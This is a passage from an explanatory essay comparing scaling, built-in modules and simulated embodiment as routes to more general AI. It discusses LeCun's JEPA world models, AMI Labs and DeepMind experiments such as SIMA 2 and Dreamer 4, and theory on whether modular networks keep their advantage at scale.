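C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s_t+1 = W(s_t, a_t)

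Here s₀ is the current state, W is the world model and C is the cost. The parts are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, just as training does for parameters. After some rounds of improvement, the robot carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

The cost part has two components. One is fixed and contains basic drives that the designers choose, such as avoiding damage. The other, a critic, learns from the records in memory to predict the fixed component's future output. LeCun also lets the actor skip planning and respond directly, as experienced drivers do on a familiar road.

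The main attraction is that a new goal needs only a new cost function, because the world model already covers how glasses fall. LeCun also claims a safety benefit. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes an interview in which he says of such systems that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This claim is too strong, because a search for the lowest predicted cost will also find any actions that the world model wrongly predicts to be good, and designers can state a goal badly.

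The configurator is the weakest part of the plan. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a complicated task into manageable steps. Minsky's worry applies here, since a part that can determine what every task requires already has much of the ability that needed explaining. Open-ended projects would also need the configurator more than any other part.

### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

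The plan requires a world model that can learn from video, but the details of most video are unpredictable. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) explains LeCun's view that someone who imagines a glass hitting the floor doesn't predict where each splinter will land. LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) therefore predicts a summary of the next image rather than the image itself.

An encoder E turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor P takes the current embedding and an action, and predicts the next embedding. Training reduces the error

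‖P(E(x_now), a) − E(x_next)‖²

Because the encoder is learning too, it can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict, such as the splinters. But it can also leave out everything else, by producing the same list for every image, and the prediction error will then be zero. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes this failure, known as collapse, as one of the central challenges in training these models. A common remedy is an extra penalty that forces the embeddings of different images to spread out.

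Summaries make planning much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta system for robots, plans an action in about 16 seconds, while a method that generates every pixel takes about four minutes. But a summary helps only if it keeps the useful information. 蒋 quotes Randall Balestriero, who works on these models with LeCun, as saying that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information they extract is useful. Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, questions whether models should compress the world so heavily. Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce pixels but can still make its predictions in an abstract form.

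*From Tokens to States* (2026) raises the more basic objection that language models already do something similar. They output words, but their internal states can track a situation, such as the position in a board game, and a longer chain of reasoning lets them plan further ahead. If this is right, LeCun can still argue that JEPA is more efficient, but not that it is a wholly different kind of system. JEPA is also a training method, not a module, so its successes support the modular view only when the system using it has separate modules for prediction, cost and action.

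### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun now works on these ideas at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which was founded in late 2025 and, according to 蒋, has raised over $1 billion. The company's aims include persistent memory, reasoning and planning. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI vice-president saying the company is in a "research and building phase". The public evidence is therefore mainly research papers.

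The most relevant of these is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several world models. The top model predicts furthest ahead, in the least detail, and passes a predicted state down as a goal for the model below. The bottom model produces the movements. In a test where a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using images, a single world model succeeded in 18% of attempts and a stack of three in 73%, with less computation spent on planning. The upper levels had dropped the exact position of the legs but kept the robot's location in the maze, which is needed to plan a route.

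Zhang and colleagues also came close to a matched comparison. They trained a stack in the same way on the same data, but with one kind of embedding shared by all levels. It succeeded about half as often in the maze. But in two of their other three simulated environments, the two designs performed about equally. Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%.

Real scenes were harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues used videos of people steering robot arms in many different rooms. Because a room is easier to predict than an arm, the encoder represented the room but not the robot, which made it useless for planning. They fixed this by also training the system to work out which action had led from one state to the next. A two-level system then planned movements closer to the human operators' than a single-level one did, but no robot carried out the plans.

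Another AMI paper is about learning from less data. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text encoder on different descriptions of the same scene instead of on predicting the next word. They measured how often texts that the encoder treats as similar belong to images that a vision model treats as similar. Their encoder, with 109 million parameters, agreed with the vision model more than any language model they tested did, including one with 72 billion. On the same collection of texts, a model trained to predict the next word needed 42 times as many samples to reach the same agreement. This is a large gain in sample efficiency, but agreeing with a vision model doesn't mean being good at a task. The gain also came from better training pairs, not from separate modules.

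The best evidence from physical robots comes from *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The project came from Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as AMI's work. The system has a fixed encoder, a predictor that learns from recordings of 12 types of robot, and a search procedure. Given a picture of the desired result, the search looks for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. A real robot arm grasped, lifted and placed objects using this method.

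RoboJEPA also gives some support to the case for scale. Its predictors ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and their error fell smoothly as training computation grew. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object they were holding. The division into parts was the same at every size, so the improvement here came from scale.

It is also unclear how separate the parts should be. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained perception, a world model and a part that proposes actions together, so that each influenced the shared encoder. Their system reached its goal in 93.5% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, which learns no actions and has to search for them. Because the two systems also planned differently, joint training may not explain the whole difference. The result is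 compatible with LeCun's proposal, since differentiable parts can be trained together. It is more of a problem for Belova and colleagues, who want organisations to swap specialist models in and out like Lego bricks.

These experiments have not yet tested LeCun's full design. None of the systems has a configurator or a trained critic, and in the planning tests the cost function is just the distance between a predicted state and a picture of the goal. AMI has shown that stacked world models can help with planning in small simulated worlds, which is useful but still far from the household robot that LeCun's supporters have in mind.

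### A network that proposes and a program that checks

A *neuro-symbolic* system, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), combines a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. In AlphaGeometry, the program receives a geometry problem in a formal language and derives every fact it can from the points and lines in the diagram. If the statement to prove is not among those facts, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side. The program adds it and derives again, and the two steps repeat until the program finds a proof or runs out of time.

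The program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems without the language model and 25 with it. A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Belova and colleagues want to extend this approach to fields such as medicine and law, by first writing down each field's concepts and rules in a form a computer can use.

There are two problems with relying on this example. First, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, so competition mathematics does not need a separate rule-following reasoner. Checkers remain very useful for training models and for confirming results like the Yang–Mills proof, but that is a more modest role. Second, nobody knows how to write a checker for much open-ended work. For example, no set of rules would have detected that the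 literature website made by Mollick's model was joyless.

### Routers, experts and tools

Designers can also leave the division of labour to training. In this approach the system contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them to use. The router receives an input x and gives each expert i a weight g_i(x), which is zero for all but a few. The chosen experts process the input, and the system adds up their weighted outputs:

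y = g₁(x)f₁(x) + g₂(x)f₂(x) + … + g_n(x)f_n(x)

where f_i(x) is the output of expert i. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so an expert that does slightly better on some kind of input tends to receive more of it and improve further.

Many large language models use this method under the name *mixture of experts*. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* counts these models as evidence that the industry is moving towards modular minds, but the name is misleading. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a typical model, which has 32 layers with eight experts in each. In every layer, the router picks two experts for each fragment of text, so a single sentence can pass through hundreds of combinations of experts. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no clear pattern. The router's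 choices depended more on syntax, such as the indentation of computer code.

A mixture-of-experts model is therefore only weakly modular. Its experts have no easily named functions, and they aren't narrowly connected, because they all read from and write to the same internal stream of numbers. Developers usually also push the router to use every expert about equally, to keep the hardware busy, whether or not the subject matter divides that way. The design is meant to add parameters without adding computation per word, which makes it a technique for scaling.

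Routing between whole models is much more modular. In the proposal by Belova and colleagues, a small general model splits up a question about a new drug, sending the legal part to one specialist model and the biochemistry to another. The specialists then reconcile their findings. Each specialist has a clear subject, and they might exchange only a few sentences. But the general model has to divide the question correctly, and a good question about a drug may not divide neatly into law and biochemistry.

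Tools attached to a language model belong on the same spectrum. A calculator receives an expression and returns a number, so it is a better example of a module than anything inside a mixture of experts. A file of notes is a looser kind of module, because the language model controls what goes into it and when it is read. Such notes did not make the models better at Earthborne Rangers. Most AI agents of 2026 combine a monolithic model with modular tools, and experiments on the harness could show how much of their success comes from the tools.

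### Whether hand-built structure always loses

Sutton's bitter lesson, that general methods eventually outperform hand-built knowledge, seems to count against all of these designs. The usual reply is that the successful general methods have built-in structure too. For example, a convolution can turn a 100-by-100-pixel image into a map of the same size with only nine parameters, because it applies the same three-by-three-pixel detector everywhere. Connecting every pixel to every point on the map would take 100 million parameters.

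People also designed attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. For each word, attention compares a list of numbers with similar lists for the other words available to it, and takes the most information from the words that match best. Training determines what counts as a good match.

This reply shows that design matters, but it gives little support to the case for modules. Convolution and attention make some patterns easier to learn, but neither is dedicated to a function such as memory or planning. Such advantages can also disappear with more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) found that transformers without convolution did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million. Built-in modules could lose their advantage in the same way, and only matched comparisons at several sizes can show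 whether they do.

A better answer for LeCun is that his 2022 plan largely follows Sutton's advice to build in only search and learning. The actor searches, and the world model learns from data. LeCun also specifies where the search takes place and which parts it consults. That is far less knowledge than the chess researchers put into their programs, although the configurator may turn out to need much more.

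### What the modular view predicts

A robot with a separate world model should be able to take on new goals without relearning how objects move. After training on some chores, it should do nearly as well on different chores with the same objects once it is given a new objective. A system that goes straight from images to actions should need new demonstrations for those new chores. It would count against the modular view if the direct system did equally well on new goals after the same training, or if engineers had to retrain the world model for every chore.

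Built-in modules should also reduce the number of examples a system needs to learn new combinations of familiar elements, and this advantage should persist in larger systems. If monolithic networks needed more examples than modular networks of equal scale only when both were small, modules would be a way of coping with limited computation, and their absence would not explain why today's largest models still learn slowly.

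The last prediction concerns learning from practice. Researchers could take a language model that doesn't improve at an unfamiliar board game and, without changing the model, add a memory that learns from each game and a planner that consults it. If the modular view is right, scores should then rise over 30 games. The view would be in doubt if scores stayed flat after several serious attempts at such a design, or if the next generation of ordinary language models improved just as quickly with only a file of notes.

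## The case for learning through a simulated body

A larger network and a more modular one can both learn from the same recorded text and video. Defenders of simulated embodiment think that learning from recordings is what causes the gaps between AI and human abilities. They draw on arguments about the meaning of words and about evolution, and on the observation that every creature we agree to call intelligent has a body.

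### Harnad and the Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) argues that meaning can't come from symbols alone, and that some symbols must connect to things in the world. It gives the example of trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols the learner didn't understand.

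In Harnad's solution, a learner receives sensory experience and feedback on whether it has named things correctly, until it can reliably tell a horse from a donkey. Only a basic vocabulary has to be learned through the senses, because those words can then be used to define others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes.

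This solution does not require a body. Harnad's behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad includes manipulating objects in a list of human abilities but not in the test. A model that takes in photographs can do much of what the test requires without moving. The argument therefore counts mainly against systems that learn from text alone, and its strength even against those is uncertain. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits surprise at how well ChatGPT does without "direct sensorimotor grounding", and suggests that language on such a scale has helpful constraints of its own. *Understanding AI* (2024) presents the opposing view, that large amounts of text mirror the world well enough to give models an elementary kind of grounding.

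Philosophers also disagree about what "understanding" means, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word, which seems wise here too. A system could lack meaning in Harnad's sense and still do excellent work, so missing grounding explains a capability gap only if it makes performance worse. Experiments can test whether text and images make up for the missing grounding.

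### Brooks and the order of evolution

Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish, while language and abstract reasoning appeared only very recently. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded from this that moving and sensing must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning would be fairly simple to add afterwards.

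Brooks's robots had layers that each connected sensing directly to movement. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central model of their surroundings, because a robot can always look again. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) called embodiment one of two cornerstones of this approach. The other was situatedness, which means dealing directly with the world as it is at that moment.

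AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Systems that can't reliably clear a table have proved famous theorems, so AI didn't need physical skill to reason mathematically. Brooks was right, however, that physical skills would be hard to build. Researchers call this gap between machines' reasoning and their physical skill Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Critics saw limits to the approach at the time. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts but doubted that it could reach human intelligence. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that agents could work in real software environments such as operating systems. Many AI agents now do. A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the errors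 is already acting and getting feedback from its actions, so defenders of embodiment need to explain what a body would add.

Brooks's views also only partly support the case for simulation. He wanted robots to operate in the real world from the start, because designers of simplified worlds tend to leave out whatever is difficult.

### Every agreed example has a body

The third argument covers simulated bodies as well as physical ones. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop in August 2025, observes that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents are embodied. It hypothesises that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. It defines an embodied system as one that senses its environment and acts on it, copes with delays between the two, and keeps an identity over time. Such a system can be physical,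 biological or simulated.

But people, dolphins and octopuses also all consist of living cells, need food and have a long evolutionary history, so we can't tell from these examples which of their shared features matters. Fellous and colleagues also suggest defining intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that helps an organism learn, survive and reproduce. No language model could meet that definition, whatever its abilities, so adopting it settles part of the question in advance.

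Children with spinal muscular atrophy typically develop normal intelligence, although many never crawl or walk. They can still see and hear, and they influence other people, so they are not passive observers. But their development makes it hard to argue that handling objects is essential to thinking.

### An artificial beaver and an artificial stomach

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) turned the evolutionary argument into a research programme and proposed an *embodied Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam, either as a robot or in simulation. Researchers would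 begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates.

Zador and colleagues expect that most of the work towards general AI will be in matching animals, and that the step from there to people is considerably smaller. Brooks expected the same, and AI's success in mathematics makes this look less likely than it did in 2022. The evidence Zador and colleagues give is also ambiguous. They stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need or acquire them very quickly. A foal that stands within hours of birth has learned little of that skill from its own experience. Its inherited structure is a strong inductive bias, which supports built-in design at least as much as embodied learning. An advocate of embodied learning could reply that evolution found this structure by testing countless bodies, but engineers might be able to copy the result without repeating the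 process.

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes external embodiment, meaning interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, meaning a continuous record of the system's own state. In people, that state includes hunger, temperature and fatigue, which influence what we notice, remember and decide. *Neuron* published the paper in April 2026, according to *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026).

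Kadambi and colleagues illustrate what AI lacks mainly with a picture of about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human body. Even newborns respond to such figures, but one model took the dots for a constellation. Newer models did better, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees disrupted all three that the researchers tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers concede that more training and better designs will probably fix such failures. If so, the failures are poor evidence that a model needs a body. The dots also have no obvious connection with hunger or fatigue.

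The proposed tests are more useful. In one, an agent would live in a simulated environment where its energy and temperature drift, so it would sometimes have to leave its assigned task to rest or find food. In another, one agent's internal state would affect another's, and researchers would see whether the agents helped each other. Kadambi and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple learning agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked.

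Internal states might improve reliability, since an agent that registered its own uncertainty could stop and ask. But the signals for these states need not imitate biology. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’* mentions uncertainty, processing load and confidence as candidates. A language model could track all three without limbs or a simulated world, and the part that tracked them would closely resemble a specialised module.

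### Why simulate the body?

A physical robot learns slowly because it can only practise in real time and a bad fall can end the experiment. In a simulator, a fall does no damage, and researchers can restart from the same position with one thing changed. They can also run many copies at once. Four thousand simulated robots moving at normal speed collect more than five months of experience every hour. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues took under four minutes to train a controller for walking on flat ground, using thousands of simulated four-legged robots on a single graphics chip.

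Detailed bodies are much slower to simulate. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual fruit fly whose wings beat about 200 times a second, so the simulator has to advance in steps of around a tenth of a millisecond. On one processor core, 10 milliseconds of flight took 421.5 milliseconds to simulate, about 42 times as long as the flight itself. Training was practical only because the researchers spread the work over many processors, which cut the training time from weeks to days or hours.

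### One training cycle, in a simulated fly

The simulated fly's flight training is an example of learning through a body. Its task was to follow the paths of real flies that researchers had filmed. At each moment, the simulator calculates what the fly's senses would register, such as the direction of gravity and the angles of its joints. A steering command specifies where its body should go next. A neural network called the controller receives all this information and produces motor commands, which adjust a regular wingbeat.

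The simulator then calculates how the air pushes on the wings and moves the body accordingly. The fly's reward is higher when its body and wings match the recording more closely. Its new position produces new sensations, and the cycle repeats.

Learning takes place alongside this loop. A second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves that estimate towards

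r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a wing command tips the fly over and the rewards that follow are lower than the critic predicted. The critic lowers its estimate for that command in that situation, and the controller becomes less likely to repeat it. Flight took roughly 100 million simulation steps to learn, and walking about a billion.

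The simulated fly has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. A network trained only on recordings of good flight would rarely see the odd positions that its own errors produce, so it would get little practice at recovering from them. This is the most practical argument for learning by acting, and it doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

### What a detailed body contains

Vaxenburg and colleagues took microscope images of a female fly and divided its body into 67 parts, connected by 66 joints that together allow 102 independent movements. They measured the mass of each part, gave the feet a grip that works on ceilings, and added senses of sight, balance, touch and body position. They also simplified a lot, making the wings rigid, replacing muscles with motors, and using formulas to approximate the air without calculating every swirl.

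The fly can also reuse what it has learned. Vaxenburg and colleagues froze the trained flight controller and added a network that received images from the fly's eyes and sent it steering commands. The fly learned to keep its height over bumpy ground and to steer through a winding trench. Defenders of specialised modules could also cite this design, because it separates steering from flight control.

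The virtual rat in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, by Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), has 74 independent movements, 38 of which its controller can drive directly. The controller receives the body's current state and the next 20 to 200 milliseconds of a real rat's movements, and computes the forces needed to copy them. It was trained on 847 five-second clips, or about 70 minutes of behaviour, and could then imitate movements that were not in its training data.

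Aldarondo and colleagues had also recorded from neurons in two movement-related brain regions of the living rats. Activity in the artificial network predicted the firing of those neurons better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. An *Author Correction* (2025) fixed a software error and raised the number of neurons from about 2,100 to 3,800, but the findings stayed the same.

They then gave some virtual rats between half and twice the normal mass, and others unusually light or heavy heads. These changes often made the imitation worse and the match with real neurons weaker, which suggests that the details of a body affect what a controller learns. But a rat with twice the normal mass may simply find it harder to copy the movements of a normal one. The virtual rat also never decides where to go, because a recording supplies its next movements, so it provides good evidence about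 the control of movement but little about general intelligence.

### Four kinds of realism

*Fidelity*, meaning how closely a simulation matches the real world, covers several things that researchers can improve separately. They might help with different gaps.

| Fidelity of | What it includes | Gap it might help to close |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Weight, friction, contact, air and liquids | Everyday physical skill, such as lifting a full mug |
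| Senses | Touch, balance, noise and delay as well as sight | Reliability, for example when a hand blocks the view |
| Body | Joints, muscles, mass and perhaps internal states | Learning a new movement from a few attempts |
| Other agents | People and animals with goals of their own | Open-ended work in which someone else's wishes are unclear |

These pairings are hypotheses, and more realism is not always better. The virtual fly still flew stably when its makers changed the air-force settings by 20%, so those forces could be modelled fairly roughly. Simulating a hand closing around a cup may require more accuracy. Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by O'Brien, considers this kind of contact far more complex than predicting the next word.

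The animal simulations model the body well, but the fly and the rat move alone, with no other agents to cooperate with or misunderstand. Agents in video games usually have cruder bodies but more varied worlds.

### Agents that grew up in games

In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, which generated a wide variety of simple three-dimensional worlds and games, such as finding objects or capturing a flag. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. These agents could then make progress in all but a few of the new games XLand generated, and even a person couldn't have won those few.

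Its successor, the Adaptive Agent or AdA (2023), is more relevant to the gap in learning from practice. In training, AdA had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, so reinforcement learning rewarded it for making good use of them. DeepMind then fixed AdA's parameters and gave it unfamiliar tasks. It improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as human players.

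AdA had learned to improve with practice, which the language models failed to do in the board game Earthborne Rangers. But AdA's test tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as its training tasks. Larger networks and longer memories also improved its results, which fits the explanations based on scale and specialised modules. And the repeated attempts may have mattered more than the virtual body, in which case a text game could work as well.

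In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) built an agent from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model, instead of starting from scratch. The agent sees the screen and controls the game with 96 keyboard keys and a mouse, as a person would. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, mostly on recordings of human players, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes.

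Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in these environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. After it, SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players on average, although it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. Training on text and images had therefore not given the Gemini models the ability to act in a game. But most of SIMA 2's new data showed people acting, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the agent gained from its own actions.

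SIMA 2 also did better than its predecessor in games it had never seen. In Minecraft, it completed tasks from 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 completed tasks from two. For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who had played video games but not these. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks, and at 32% in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The team had trouble keeping the players inexperienced, because they picked up the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

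SIMA 2 improved at the video game ASKA by training on its own scored attempts at tasks. One Gemini model proposed the tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. Over successive rounds, SIMA 2 passed the success threshold of 50 on every task in a fixed set and sometimes outscored human players. It learned this from experience, without new human demonstrations. But people still needed far less practice, even though SIMA 2 had a body of sorts, so embodied training had not closed the gap in sample efficiency.

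Acting in games didn't make the model better at reasoning either. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2's scores fell by about 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and training a model on new tasks often worsens its performance on old ones. Still, anyone who expects a body to improve abstract thought would have hoped for higher scores.

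### Worlds that a model invents

Commercial games take a long time to build, and an agent can run out of new things to do in them. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds instead. Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can explore in real time at 24 frames a second. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic Genie scenes, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The SIMA Team reported these trials as examples and gave no success rate.

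Genie learned how the world looks and moves from video, and no physics engine checks its predictions. Its scenes can therefore vary enormously, but their accuracy is limited. They also stay consistent for minutes, not hours. When Google opened Genie 3 to some subscribers in January 2026, it limited each generated scene to 60 seconds, which is enough time for a short task such as walking to a bridge but not for a long one such as building a bridge.

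For Dreamer 4 (2025), Hafner's team at Google DeepMind trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict what happens in Minecraft. The agent then practised inside the model's predictions, without playing the actual game. When tested in the real game, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. The rate is low, but the task can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had managed it without playing the game during training.

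Dreamer 4 learned by acting and seeing the consequences, as proponents of the embodied view recommend, but the consequences were predictions based on recordings of people. If this approach keeps improving, much of the experience that a body is supposed to provide could come from video.

### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton made a broader case in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know, and that the best human data is running out. They think future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of the answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

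Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaProof has no body, and its environment is a proof checker. Their argument is therefore about learning from the consequences of actions, and a simulated body is only one way to do that. The argument also fits the scaling explanation well, which is unsurprising because Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

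Open-ended work remains difficult to reward. Rewarding Mollick's literature website for how long visitors stayed might have favoured the version with bells to ring, even if another version was better. Many research ideas take years to prove useful, so a training signal based on their usefulness would take years to arrive. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build systems that learn from their own experience.

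### What the embodied view predicts

An agent that controls its own body should learn more than one that only watches. Researchers could record everything one agent senses and does, and train a second agent of the same size on the recording. After the same short practice on new physical tasks, the agent that had acted should do better. If the watcher did just as well across many kinds of task, what models lack would be data about bodies, and they wouldn't need to control one.

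Broad practice in simulated worlds should also teach an agent how to learn, so that it needs fewer attempts to learn a game or chore with unfamiliar rules than an equally large model trained on text and video. AdA gives some reason to expect this within one family of tasks. The prediction would be wrong if the advantage disappeared when the objects and rules came from outside that family.

The third prediction is that, if a lack of realistic experience explains the gap in physical skill, giving a simulated hand an accurate sense of touch should improve its handling of mugs and shirts. This should help more than using the same computation for extra practice in a cruder simulator. If the extra practice repeatedly helped more, learning by acting might still matter, but realism would not be what today's systems are missing.

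## Do built-in modules keep their advantage as models grow?

Defenders of scale and defenders of modules can agree that built-in structure often helps a small model. They disagree about whether this advantage lasts as models, data and computation grow. Many experiments are relevant to this question, but few compare systems with and without built-in modules at more than one size.

### Three ways the advantage could change

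The advantage could vanish, as it did in image recognition when transformers caught up with convolutional networks after training on enough pictures. It could also stay constant, with a general model always needing, say, four times as much computation as a modular one to do equally well. Or it could grow, if the modular model's error falls faster than the general model's as computation increases.

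To see how much a steeper curve matters, suppose that a general model's error is C^−0.10, where C is the computation used to train it, and that a modular model's error is C^−0.12. The numbers are invented, and the units make the two models equally good at C = 1. To match the modular model, the general model needs an amount of computation C′ for which

C′^−0.10 = C^−0.12, and therefore C′ = C^1.2

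This is C^0.2 times as much as the modular model uses, or about 4 times at C = 10^3 and about 16 times at C = 10^6. The errors look much closer, at about 0.25 and 0.19 when C = 10^6.

The table compares this with the other two possibilities. Each entry shows how many times as much computation the general model needs to reach the same error as the modular model. If the saving is constant, the modular model's error is 0.87 × C^−0.10, 13% below the general model's at every size. If the advantage vanishes, its error is 0.87 × C^−0.09, which starts 13% lower than the general model's but falls more slowly.

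| Modular model's computation | Vanishing advantage | Constant saving | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10^3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^6 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 10^9 | 0.5 | 4 | 63 |

At C = 10^3, the constant saving and the steeper curve give the same result, so we couldn't tell them apart from an experiment at that size alone. If the saving is a constant fourfold, a company without the module can catch up by using four times as many chips, which becomes easier as computation gets cheaper, as Sutton would expect. But with a steeper curve, the company would fall further behind each time its model and its rival's both grew.

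### Why matching modules could need far less data

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) make the theoretical case for a steeper curve in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. The combinations of input values multiply with each added dimension, as they did for the robot whose objects differed in five properties. If covering one dimension takes ten examples, covering m dimensions takes about 10^m, so a monolithic network with no other information about the task needs exponentially more data as m grows.

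Now suppose that the right answer is a sum of k simpler functions:

y(x) = [y₁(U₁x) + y₂(U₂x) + … + y_k(U_kx)] / √k

Here x is the full input, and each U_j reduces it to b numbers, where b is small. Each y_j is a module that receives only those b numbers. If b is 1, a module only has to learn how the answer varies along a single line. About ten examples may be enough for that, and one set of examples can train all the modules together. A larger input makes the U_j longer but doesn't make the functions y_j more complex.

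Boopathy and colleagues make this precise by treating a network as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification that lets them calculate its expected error. In their model, the amount of data a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with m. The amount a modular network needs depends on b and not on m, provided it has enough data for its parameters. The theory also predicts a steeper curve for the modular network, because extra parameters reduce a monolithic network's error more slowly as m increases.

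They first tested this on sums of sine waves, each varying along its own direction through the input. The monolithic networks needed roughly exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions grew, as predicted. But modular networks with ordinary training did even worse. Their modules started with random directions, and the right ones were hard to find through training.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before ordinary training. For any proposed set of directions, the program calculates the smallest parameters that would fit the training data, and it adjusts the directions to keep those parameters small. Data that vary simply along the right directions look complicated along the wrong ones, so fitting them along the wrong ones takes larger parameters. With this step, the modular networks needed fewer examples than either alternative.

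In the second test, Compositional CIFAR-10, the network has to classify every photograph in an input made of several small ones. The modular networks with the extra step were again the most accurate for a given number of training examples, and they could classify combinations that were not in their training data. Even before ordinary training began, each module had become sensitive to a single photograph.

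These results depend on the modules matching the structure of the task. Both tests met that condition, because the researchers built each task from a known number of separate parts. The photograph test also favoured modules because the monolithic networks received all the photographs as one long list of pixels, while a practical system would process them one at a time. Even so, the modular networks needed more data as the number of dimensions grew, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them. The claim that a modular network can learn from a fixed number of examples, however large the input, therefore holds only for an idealised network so far.

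### Networks that misuse their modules

The problem with the sine waves is common. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained networks on artificial tasks with known rules. In one task, the network received two numbers and a signal that indicated how to combine them. Some networks were monolithic, and others had one module per rule but had to learn which module to use. For a third type, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module, which gave the network a perfect division of labour.

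The networks that had to learn how to divide work among their modules beat the monolithic ones only slightly. Some of their modules never became active, while others handled two rules. The perfectly divided networks did much better, but only on tasks with many rules. Most of the potential benefit therefore came from dividing the work correctly, which ordinary training often failed to do.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for specialised parts in networks without designed modules. They froze each trained network's weights (the parameters that connect its neurons) and searched for those needed for a particular function. A network that had learned both addition and multiplication used partly different weights for each, so it had specialised to some extent.

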